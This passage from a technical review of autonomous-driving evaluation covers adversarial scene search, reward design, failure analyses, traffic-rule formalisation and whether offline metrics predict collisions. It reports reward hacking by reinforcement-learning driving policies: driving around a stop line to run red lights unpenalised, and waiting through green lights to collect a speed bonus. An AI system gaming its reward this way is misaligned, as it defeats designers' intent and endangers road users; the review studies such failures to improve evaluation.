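Testing the policy on its training scenes can show that the task is possible and that the policy can learn it, but not whether it has learned to turn around in general or only what to do in those 13 scenes. To find out, the researchers would have to move the goals in other scenes and test the policy there without further training. They would also have to repeat the original test, because new training can damage old skills. They report neither test, nor any collision or off-road rates after the extra training. In their main experiment, they found no significant difference between results on training and test scenes once the policy had trained on 10,000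 scenes or more. The extra training used far fewer scenes, although the policy started it with general driving skills.

### Scenes that threaten the policy

Researchers can use a program to search for difficult scenes instead of designing them by hand. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to find the driving policy's weaknesses. This network receives a description of the scene and part of the policy's internal state, then chooses up to eight nearby objects to alter. It can change their speeds and when they appear, as well as the car's own starting state.

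The program then runs the same fixed policy in the original scene and in the altered one, with the same random numbers. At each step, it calculates a threat score from the time to collision, the distance to other objects and to the road edge, and any collision or off-road event. A run's score depends mainly on its most dangerous moments and also increases if the threat changes abruptly. The second network learns to make

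threat in the altered scene − threat in the original scene

as large as possible. In one example, a change to a vehicle cutting in raised the threat by 0.11. In another, a change to a car-following scene lowered it by 0.05. The driving policy trains on the altered scenes, and the search adapts as the policy improves.

Hu and colleagues ran their final test on NAVSIM-v2, which has a harder second stage. Between the two stages, the policy's score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 99.8 to 96.7, which means its collision rate rose from about 0.2% to 3.3%. Its score for staying in the drivable area fell from 97.8 to 93.7, so its off-road rate rose from about 2.2% to 6.3%. A policy trained on scenes chosen to be dangerous can still do much worse when the scenes get harder.

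It is less clear how much the method helped. The paper compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning, random changes to scenes, and a version that ignores the policy's state. For each of these three, all six results are identical to those of an unrelated planner in another table. This is almost certainly a copying error, and the comparison is unusable until someone corrects it. The learning curves are separate evidence in the method's favour. With the method, the policy reached a given level of collision avoidance after 2 million simulated miles, compared with 4 million for ordinary training.

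### Varied rewards in training

A self-play policy doesn't have to train among identical copies of itself, which is the best reply to BehaviorBench's central finding. Distelzweig and colleagues call Gigaflow's varied reward weights a compelling solution, but they note that it takes a very large amount of training and that the designers still have to choose a range of weights instead of a single reward.

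In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a driver trained this way in all eight kinds of traffic on Interactive1k. When set to drive normally, it caused a collision in 3.8% of runs on average, compared with 6.1% for the self-play driver with a fixed reward in the table above. This suggests that varied rewards help, though four of the eight kinds of traffic used the new driver's own network in various styles.

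The driver also waited more. It ran out of time in 23.1% of runs and reached its goal without failure in 68.4%, while the fixed-reward driver arrived in 77%. Some of the reduction in collisions may come from hesitation. Among IDM cars alone, the benefit is small. Distelzweig and colleagues report an at-fault rate of 3.7% for their own driver with varied rewards and 4.0% for the one without, but the off-road rate is higher with varied rewards (1.3% against 0.4%).

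These drivers trained for 100 billion steps of a tenth of a second, or about 317 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500 years. The tests therefore don't rule out that varied rewards work better at a larger scale. Gigaflow's code isn't public, and its policy has not been tested on BehaviorBench. Sisask and colleagues used a similar method but did not match Gigaflow's results on CARLA or Waymax.

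Wei and colleagues also gave their driver another billion steps of self-play. Its average score barely changed (58.5 to 58.7), but its at-fault rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, so more self-play can reduce collisions in varied traffic. They then used the same budget for a program that returned to a point before each failure, retried the scene in five driving styles, and trained the policy on successful retries that caused no new or earlier failures for other vehicles. This method raised the score to 66.6 and resolved 46% of the time-outs, compared with 5% for ordinary self-play. The at-fault rate was 2.6%, slightly worse than with ordinary self-play, and the off-road rate seems to have risen from 0.2% to 0.7%. These two safety rates alone would give little reason to prefer the method, although it produces a considerably more useful driver.

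*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) provides further evidence that self-play can transfer. It reports that its policy's gains persist under log replay and among separately trained policies that started from different random seeds. The log-replay result is stronger evidence because the separately trained policies still share a training method and may behave similarly.

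### One policy, many rates

Across BehaviorBench's two sets of scenes and eight kinds of traffic, the fixed-reward self-play driver has an at-fault collision rate between 0.3% (random scenes, among copies) and 21.2% (interactive scenes, log replay). None of these is its true rate. Any overall figure is a weighted average,

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …,

where each r is the rate in one combination of scenes and traffic, and each w is the share of driving that the combination represents. If 90% of drives resembled Random1k and 10% resembled Interactive1k, the driver's at-fault rate would be 1.7% among IDM cars and 10.7% with log replay. For a real city, nobody knows the weights, and real drivers may behave like none of the eight models.

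A collision or off-road rate therefore depends on the policy, the traffic around it and the set of scenes. Someone else could check a result reported as "at fault in 4.0% of Interactive1k runs among IDM cars" or compare it with another driver's, but "a 4.0% collision rate" doesn't give them enough information to do either.

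## Inspection of individual failures and of the rewards behind them

Two drivers with the same collision rate can fail for entirely different reasons, and the only way to tell is to watch the failures. Sisask and colleagues did so for the self-play policies they trained on the map of Tartu. They found dangerous and unlawful driving that neither the collision rate nor the off-road rate includes. They also found events included in those rates that no driver could have avoided.

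### Fifty-six failures in Waymax

The better of their two policies, which uses a type of neural network called a Transformer, collided in 2.20% of Waymax runs, about five times Gigaflow's rate. Sisask and colleagues looked at 56 failures and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| A vehicle appears in front of or inside the tested car | 20% |
| The car drives too close to the road edge and hits it | 18% |
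| The car turns away from the edge too sharply and its rear end hits the edge | 14% |
| A vehicle ahead or from the side brakes, and the car hits it | 14% |
| The car leaves too little room when passing another vehicle | 13% |
| The car moves into another vehicle's lane, and that vehicle hits it | 11% |
| Other | 10% |

The most common cause of failure is errors in the recordings, not bad driving. Its true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 32%, even if the 56 failures are a random sample. The share probably grows as a policy improves, because better driving doesn't remove errors in the recordings. The Gigaflow policy, which is far better, had 187 collisions in the same simulator, and in 78 of them the car was already touching something at the start.

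Nearly a third of the failures involve the road edge, and many of these look like poor control of the car's position. The six or so cases in which the car moved into an occupied lane are harder to score. If the other vehicle runs into the car's rear, AlpaSim would not count the collision, even though the car's driver caused it, because its rule counts only contact at the front or side.

### Red lights and stop signs

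Sisask and colleagues also tested their policies in CARLA, which checks for some traffic offences. The table compares the Transformer policy with Gigaflow on one of three sets of routes. Apart from the overall score, the figures are presumably events per kilometre, CARLA's usual unit.

| | Tartu policy | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.02 | 0.07 |
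| Collisions with fixed objects | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Driving off-road | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Red-light violations | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Overall score out of 100 | 29 | 93 |

The two policies look about equally good if judged only by off-road events and collisions with other road users. The large difference in their overall scores comes mostly from traffic offences.

The researchers then watched 110 of the red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. Their training simulator penalizes a car whose rectangle touches a red stop line, whereas CARLA counts a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction when the light changes. Most of these violations probably come from this difference in definitions, and in many places a driver who crosses the line before the light turns red has done nothing wrong.

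The other 16%, or about 18 violations, are more worrying. In the training simulator, the stop line crosses only the lane that enters the junction. The policy had learned to enter the oncoming lane, pass beside the line and drive through on red without a penalty. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. Neither the off-road rate nor the collision rate would show it, because the oncoming lane is part of the drivable area and an empty junction has nothing to hit.

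Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction on red. Another option is a penalty for driving in the oncoming lane, which *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists among the reward terms that researchers have used in CARLA. This second penalty would discourage the trick, but it would also discourage steering around a badly parked van. It is unclear why Gigaflow almost never ran a red light, since Sisask and colleagues believe it modelled the lights and the penalty in much the same way.

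They also watched 117 stop-sign violations:

- In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car had to deal with.
- In 24%, the car did stop to let another vehicle pass, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, the car did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

The map of Tartu doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the reward has no penalty for crossing either kind of line, so the policy had no reason to stop at an empty junction. Only the last group, about 16 violations, matters for safety. Only two of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA came from a failure to yield at a four-way stop.

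Those 15 collisions also include several that the policy could hardly have prevented. In three, another car hit the policy's car from behind. In one, another car drove into oncoming traffic and hit it head-on, and one route started with the policy's car already in a collision. Five were side-swipes, and three happened while the policy's car was overtaking in the oncoming lane.

### Broken rules without a collision

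To test directly whether the policy follows traffic rules, Sisask and colleagues built scenes on the Tartu map and judged the driving by eye. In 63 of these scenes, one vehicle approaches a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approaches on a side road with a stop line. The two would collide if both kept their speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of these scenes the vehicle on the main road wrongly gave way to the one on the side road. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so there is little sign that the policy has learned who has priority.

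The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test. The outcome changed in only one scene, where the side-road vehicle now gave way correctly. Position and speed seem to determine which vehicle goes first. This works when both vehicles follow the same rule, but a human driver on the main road would expect the side-road vehicle to wait.

Crosswalks gave similar results. With a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, drove across in front of them in 15% and passed behind them in 71%. None of these outcomes counts as a collision. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85%. That classification is debatable, and it leaves out how close the car came and how fast it was going.

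The policy did almost always follow one convention, which was to turn from the correct lane. It started in the wrong lane for a turn in 128 scenes and failed to change lanes in time in only one, though for left turns it didn't change lanes until one to three seconds before the turn. It may have learned to change lanes because turning across another lane risks a crash, which the reward does penalize.

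### Failures by type of scene

Yielding is also a weak point for a driver trained without reinforcement learning. openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted it to follow a route through junctions, training it by imitation and correction. Its failures are therefore only indirect evidence about the policies above, but the paper analyses them in unusual detail, by cause and type of scene.

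The driver was tested in AlpaSim on 433 scenes, in which the other vehicles replay their recorded paths. A run fails if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from the route.

| Version | Left the road or route | Front collision | Other | All failed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| Trained on human recordings | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
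| Also corrected on its own mistakes | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |
| The same, without the speed limit set by the vehicle ahead | 19 | 76 | 8 | 103 |

Correcting the policy's own mistakes reduced failures to stay on the road or route from 56 to 16, but front collisions stayed at 15. This makes sense because the corrections taught the policy only where to steer, not when to slow down. A hand-written rule that limits the car's speed based on its distance from the vehicle ahead prevents most of the front collisions. A lower off-road rate is therefore no reason to expect a lower collision rate.

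Scores also varied by type of scene. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final version averaged 0.96 for following a lane in the city and for cruising on a highway, but only 0.72 for left turns. The 80 scenes with turns accounted for half of all the points it lost.

Across three training runs, the final version had 44 front collisions that were its fault. Ten happened in left turns, and in nine of those it hit crossing or oncoming traffic. Of the 12 at stops or when starting from a stop line, eight were with crossing traffic. In right turns it mostly hit stationary vehicles (7 of 12). For 35 of the collisions, Gao and colleagues could compare the car's timing with the human driver's. The car was ahead of the human in 31 of them, by a median of two seconds, so many of these crashes look like a failure to wait.

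Waiting at a red light doesn't reliably improve the score in this test. The scoring program ignores traffic lights, so running a red light is penalized only if it leads to a crash. If the car stops correctly but sets off a little later than the human did, the replayed vehicle behind drives into it. Even making the car stop exactly where the human did, and for as long, didn't clearly improve the score.

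### Traffic rules as formulas

Sisask and colleagues report that they haven't yet found a general way to determine whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line, which makes it hard to count failures to yield and penalize them. Stopping is the wrong criterion because a car on an empty side road has no need to stop. Entering the junction after the other car isn't enough either, because a car that simply arrived late would pass. Checking whether the car on the main road had to brake is also unreliable, because a nervous driver brakes when there is no need. In the Tartu tests, cars on the main road often gave way to cars that should have waited for them.

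Other researchers have tried to write traffic law in a form that a program can check. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues did this for highways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, using German regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the work to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They note that mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, compared with 16.1% for following too closely.

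Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some later moment" and O means "at some earlier moment". A simplified rule for stop signs could read

G(in the junction ⇒ O(standing at the stop line)).

The *metric* version of the logic can also express durations, for example that the car must have stood at the line within the past ten seconds. For right of way, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff give each approach to a junction a number based on its sign: 1 for a stop sign, 2 for a yield sign, 3 for no sign, and 4 or 5 on a priority road, depending on the direction of travel. The vehicle with the higher number goes first.

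This determines who should wait, which is part of what the Tartu researchers need. A person must still decide what "standing" and "at the line" mean in metres per second and metres. In about 28 of the 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, the car stopped in the wrong place, so whether they count could depend on the tolerance chosen for "at the line". *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) treats translating the rule into logic and giving each term a concrete meaning as separate tasks. Legal exceptions go into the rule's condition, so that the rule doesn't apply in those cases.

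The junction rules also leave out pedestrians, cyclists, congestion and obstructed views, so they couldn't have been used to judge the crosswalk tests. They cover the part of the law that is easiest to state precisely, and a driver could obey them all and still endanger pedestrians.

A formula can also detect excessive caution. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) includes the rule that a vehicle must eventually enter a junction if its light is green. A car that never moves has perfect off-road and collision rates but breaks this rule.

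*TrafficSignBench* (2026) applies automatic checks on a larger scale, covering the rules for 34 traffic signs in 5,800 closed-loop test scenes. It found that planners that score well on the usual measures can follow these rules poorly. As with the planted rules on German highways, a program can count violations reliably once someone has defined the rule exactly.

Even a precise rule can be hard to teach through rewards. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) used distance-based rewards to teach a car to stop at red lights and crosswalks, but the car didn't stop consistently. The paper then added an imaginary vehicle ahead for the car to stop behind. This in effect turns a traffic rule into a collision to avoid, which these policies learn to do well.

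### The break-even crash risk

For collisions and leaving the road, the event that researchers count is usually also the event they penalize in training. The size of the penalty determines how much crash risk is worth taking. Suppose that arriving earns G, a collision costs K and ends the run, and standing still earns nothing. If p is the probability of a crash, driving has the higher expected reward when

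(1 − p) × G − p × K > 0, or p < G / (G + K).

Cornelisse and colleagues trained their 2025 agents with a goal reward of G = 1 and a collision penalty of K = 0.75. If a collision ended the run, driving would have a higher expected reward than standing still until the crash probability reached 1/1.75, or 57%.

Other recent rewards have similar break-even points. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 100 for arrival and −50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses 25 for arrival, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for either hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. For their driver with varied rewards, Distelzweig and colleagues used a penalty that grows with speed and includes a random number between 0 and 3.

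| Reward | Arrival | Collision | Break-even crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | −0.75 | 57% |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, at 10 m/s | 1 | −1 to −4 | 50% to 20% |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 100 | −50 | 67% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, vehicle | 25 | −10 | 71% |
| The same, pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 63% |

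The table is based on the assumption that a collision ends the run, and it omits all other reward terms. Including some of these terms, such as rewards for progress, would raise the break-even risk further.

The 2025 agents could still earn 0.25 by arriving after a collision, so they had even less incentive to avoid one. An agent that always arrives eventually earns more reward by driving than by standing still, as long as it averages fewer than 1.33 collisions per trip.

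Timing changes this slightly, because the learning algorithm multiplies rewards by 0.99 for every tenth of a second they lie in the future. A collision early in the run therefore outweighs the later reward for arriving, but a single collision within the last 2.8 seconds before arrival still leaves a positive total when discounted to the start of the run.

Under the same discount, arriving a second later reduces the value of the goal by about 10%. If a crash ended the run, saving that second would be worth up to about five percentage points of added crash risk.

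This describes the agents' incentive, not what they learned to do. In the average test scene, 0.44% of agents collided, which is less than a hundredth of the break-even risk. Standing still is the wrong comparison for an agent that can usually arrive without crashing.

### Published rewards under the same test

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of test to rewards from earlier research. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten in detail, usually asking the papers' authors for missing information. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a drive that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway and one in which the car stays parked.

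Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total for driving and crashing than for staying parked. One of them, the reward for Dosovitskiy and colleagues' early CARLA driver, gave a point for every metre of progress, so a one-kilometre drive that crashed halfway earned about 501 points and a parked car earned none. By Knox and colleagues' reading, this reward deducted 0.00002 points for wrecking the car, the same number it gave for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

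The other two rewards put the parked car ahead of the crash, so they have a break-even risk below 100%. When standing still has a value of its own, the formula becomes

p = (arrival − parked) / (arrival − crash).

For a 2018 study of junctions with obstructed views, the totals are 0.8 for arriving, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for crashing. The break-even risk is 1.8/10.9, or 16.5% per trip. For LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, it is 3.8%. (The paper's appendix gives the LeTS-Drive crash a total of −516, which would mean 18%. The reward formula itself gives about −2,342, which does produce 3.8%.)

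A LeTS-Drive trip is only about 40 metres long, so at the break-even risk of 3.8% the car would crash about once per kilometre. At the junction study's break-even point, it would crash once every 110 metres. Knox and colleagues compared these distances with American crash records and a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

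One objection is that a realistic penalty would stop an untrained agent from ever learning to drive. Cornelisse and colleagues explain in their appendix that agents early in training hit things far more often than they reach their goals, so they may learn to stay where they are. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting with a small penalty, then raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. That seems a good answer in principle, though they didn't try it.

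A more serious limitation is that a reward can fail the test and still produce a careful driver. In *CaRL*, Jaeger and colleagues give their planner 100 points for completing its route. A collision ends the run and deducts one point, so a crash halfway earns 49 points, far more than standing still. Yet the trained planner hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, an earlier planner with a more complicated reward, and it hardly ever hit pedestrians. For a planner that can finish the route, the main deterrent to crashing halfway is losing the remaining 50 points.

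The Tartu study offers more direct evidence, because the penalties varied from agent to agent. Agents with a very small penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but once the coefficient exceeded 0.25 (the maximum was 1), raising it further made no difference. 49% of collisions involved a vehicle with a penalty coefficient below 0.1, although only about a fifth of all pairs of vehicles include one. Very small penalties do lead to worse driving, but above a certain level the size of the penalty is a poor predictor of how often a policy will crash.

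The break-even risk can't predict a collision rate, but it shows that the total reward is a poor measure of safety, since a policy could earn a high total and still crash often. It also matters when the policy has no safe way to reach its goal and must choose between taking a risk and waiting. These situations are rare, so average rates give little information about them.

### Rewards since 2021

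Reward design still gets too little attention, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Knox and colleagues had found that all eight research teams who told them how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the driving looked satisfactory. This can fit a reward to one simulator and one learning algorithm. It also means that a collision rate may be low partly because the researchers chose the reward that produced it.

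Some later work tests or changes the reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's preferences, though the measure can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds terms for risk, so that the agent loses reward before it hits anything. In dense traffic this reduced the collision rate from 61.9% to 38.8%, which is a large improvement, but the driver still crashed in more than a third of its runs.

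Extra reward terms can also create new loopholes. Roach's reward includes a bonus for driving at the right speed, and the right speed at a red light is zero. Jaeger and colleagues found that the policy sometimes learned to wait through green lights, because the light would soon turn red again and it could keep collecting the bonus. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down when approaching a green light. Off-road and collision rates would not reveal this behavior.

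Their own solution is to reward only progress along the route and to design the reward so that the policy that maximizes it also gets the highest possible benchmark score. This closes the green-light loophole, because a waiting car earns nothing. But the choice of benchmark then matters more, because the policy learns any flaws in the benchmark, and the score can't reveal flaws in a definition it shares with the reward.

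The red-light violations in the Tartu study show the value of a separate check. The training simulator never recorded a violation when the car drove around the stop line. Sisask and colleagues discovered this behaviour only when they tested the policy in CARLA, which defines a red-light violation differently.

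## Whether offline scores and near misses predict collisions

Running the Tartu policy through a second simulator exposed its trick with the stop line. Other researchers make such comparisons across many drivers, scoring each with a simple measure and a more demanding one to check whether the two agree. The simple measure may be an *offline* score, which judges planned paths against recorded data in an open-loop test, or a count of near misses. Good drivers collide so rarely that measuring their collision rates takes a great deal of testing, much of which could be avoided if either measure predicted collisions.

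### Eight planners on two benchmarks

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners that drive from sensor data. Eight planners had complete results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. In the version of NAVSIM used, the planner proposes a single four-second path, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA, with 220 short routes and traffic that reacts.

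NAVSIM multiplies three scores: one for avoiding at-fault collisions, one for staying in the drivable area, and a weighted average of progress, time-to-collision and comfort. The table lists the planners from lowest to highest Bench2Drive score. All scores are out of 100.

| Planner | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Progress | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
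| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 96.8 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |

*Rank correlation* measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

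ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of planners and d is the difference between a planner's two ranks. For the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores, SafeDrive's ranks differ by two and four other planners' by one, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90.

The sub-scores agree less well with the Bench2Drive ranking. Progress has a correlation of 0.83, the drivable-area score 0.71, time-to-collision 0.59, and the collision score only 0.45. A *ceiling effect* explains much of the low collision correlation. Seven of the eight planners have collision scores between 97.8 and 98.6, so a few scenes can change their order, which is weak evidence of how they differ.

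Distance from the human driver's path is an even weaker predictor. For a different set of seven planners, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between this distance and the closed-loop score, though the seven pairs of results in their table give −0.14. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller distance should mean better driving, but with seven planners neither value is distinguishable from zero.

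Eight planners are also very few. An approximate 95% interval for the collision score's correlation runs from −0.4 to 0.9, and the one for progress from 0.3 to 0.97. The same planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs, more than the gap between Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. Recalculating the correlations without SafeDrive shows how much depends on a single planner:

| NAVSIM measure | All eight planners | Without SafeDrive |
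|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Progress | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Without SafeDrive, staying on the road becomes a better predictor than progress. The data therefore support the claim that the composite score is informative, but they don't support a firm ranking of its parts.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's low closed-loop score to caution, because Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. This explanation fits their data poorly. The scores they compare follow a version of the rules that reports slow driving separately, and SafeDrive makes more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both beat it in Bench2Drive.

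Even a correlation of 0.90 would not mean that NAVSIM predicts collisions. The Bench2Drive score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hits another vehicle and finishes the route gets 60, while one that stops safely halfway gets 50. This helps explain why progress predicts this score well. The study doesn't compare NAVSIM's collision score with the number of collisions in Bench2Drive, which would be the more relevant test.

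### Larger comparisons of offline scores

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of TransFuser, a driver trained by imitation. The variants differ in their image network, sensors, length of training, and how much of the network the researchers switched off at random during the test. Each variant drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres in CARLA. The researchers then correlated each offline metric with CARLA's driving score using Pearson's coefficient, which compares the values themselves rather than their ranks.

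The strongest predictor was an *uncertainty-weighted error*, with a correlation of 0.69. To calculate it, the researchers run a model several times on the same recorded moment, each time with different randomly chosen parts switched off. If its outputs vary a lot, the model is uncertain, and its error at that moment gets more weight. The best earlier metric reached 0.61. Two metrics from a 2018 study that had looked promising in simpler tests reached 0.56 and 0.22, and NAVSIM's composite score also did worse than the new metric.

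A correlation of 0.69 accounts for just under half of the variation in driving scores (0.69² is 0.48). It may also be too high, since the metric combines several errors with tuned weights, and Aich and colleagues don't say which models they used for the tuning. Measuring uncertainty with several separately trained models raised the correlation to 0.80. When the researchers applied a single model's uncertainty to all 82 models, the correlation was still 0.67 or 0.73, depending on which model supplied the uncertainty. The metric therefore seems to work mainly by picking out moments that are difficult for any driver.

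Offline scores agree more closely with closed-loop scores when the two tests resemble each other. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second stage of NAVSIM-v2, in which Rowe and colleagues' camera-based driver lost several points. This stage presents artificial images from positions near the recorded path and gives the most weight to the positions closest to where the planner's first path ended. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Distance from the human path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score.

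Both tests use nuPlan scenes and similar definitions of collisions, progress and the drivable area, which partly explains why their results agree. The 83 planners also include simple baselines that just hold their current motion, and any sensible score would separate those from a good planner. *NAVSIM* (2024) found that its score agreed better with closed-loop results when the closed-loop run lasted 4 seconds than when it lasted 15, as expected if small errors accumulate.

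Even on difficult scenes, the planner that stays closest to the human path may not drive best. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five planners and found that VAD stayed closest to the human path but UniAD drove best in a closed loop. In the seven-planner comparison above, UniAD stayed closer to the human path than VAD, but VAD drove slightly better. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining a score from recorded data with a closed-loop test in reacting traffic, and treating the recorded-data score only as a proxy. That is sensible, but BehaviorBench showed that the closed-loop result depends heavily on the choice of traffic model.

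### Simulated drives and real ones

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real drives by an automated car with simulator reconstructions of the same drives, using the same driving policy in both. It measured the smallest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane, in 138 drives through intersections and 75 on curvy roads. For both measures, the correlation between simulation and reality was above 0.9.

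The study uses this agreement to reduce the amount of real driving needed. Write F for a measurement on the road and G for its simulated counterpart. The estimate of the real average is

average of (F − βG) over the paired drives + β × average of G over additional simulated drives,

where β depends on how closely the two are related. The first term corrects the simulator's bias, and the second makes use of cheap simulation. For the smallest distance at intersections, 138 real drives and 781 additional simulated ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone.

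This is good evidence for those two averages, but much weaker evidence about collisions. The average smallest distance was about ten metres, so most of these drives were not close calls. If the nearest car is 30 metres away in one scene and 5 metres away in another, even a mediocre simulator will reproduce the difference, and the correlation will be high even if the simulator is off by half a metre. Luo and colleagues note that their method concerns averages and doesn't cover rare, extreme events. If none of the real drives contains a collision, simulated collisions can't be correlated with real ones.

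Two other results from the same study show that agreement isn't always high. For a four-legged robot trained by reinforcement learning, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07. In nuPlan, open-loop and closed-loop tests agreed only moderately on whether the time-to-collision at an intersection fell below one second (0.43).

A simulator can also match reality on one measurement of a manoeuvre but not on another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a learned controller's J-turns in simulation and on a real vehicle. In a J-turn, a reversing car spins round to face the direction it is travelling. The largest angle between where the car pointed and where it was moving was about 85° in simulation and 87.6° in reality. But sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times as high in simulation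 as in reality, and body roll was about a tenth as large.

Speed may explain much of the difference in acceleration. The simulated car reached 12.8 metres per second and the real one 5.6. On the same curve, sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so the simulated car's would be about five times as high. Speed can't explain the difference in roll, because the faster simulated car should have leaned more, not less. A safety test that relied on this simulator to predict rollovers could be badly wrong even though the car's path looked right.

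Aich and colleagues tested offline scores more directly, using two small real vehicles. One was a radio-controlled car that drove around a pedestrian plaza, and the other was a robot that faced toy traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing its path. The uncertainty-weighted error predicted performance best in the robot's staged scenes. On the plaza, it best predicted whether the car would complete the route, but a plain error in steering and throttle better predicted the overall driving score. It is unknown whether either result holds for full-sized cars.

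*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, lists perception quality, the car's path and the similarity of sensor data among the things studies compare. Even a close match on all three does not establish how often a car would crash.

### Time-to-collision and post-encroachment time

Road safety researchers have long used near misses because crashes are too rare to count over short periods. According to *HERMES* (2026), the two most common measures of near misses go back to work by Hayward in 1972 and Cooper in 1984.

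*Time-to-collision* (TTC) is the time left until two road users collide if both keep their current speed and direction. For one car following another, it is

TTC = s / (v_F − v_L), if v_F > v_L,

where s is the gap between them, v_F the speed of the follower and v_L the speed of the leader. A car that is travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 15, has a TTC of 20/5, or 4 seconds. Researchers usually record the smallest value during an encounter.

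*Post-encroachment time* (PET) applies when two paths cross. It is

PET = t₂ − t₁,

where t₁ is the moment the first road user leaves the shared area and t₂ the moment the second enters it. Suppose a pedestrian steps clear of a car's path when the car is 6 metres away and moving at a steady 8 metres per second. The PET is 6/8, or 0.75 seconds. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) used this calculation with a real automated vehicle. A collision has no such interval, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) gives it a PET of 0.

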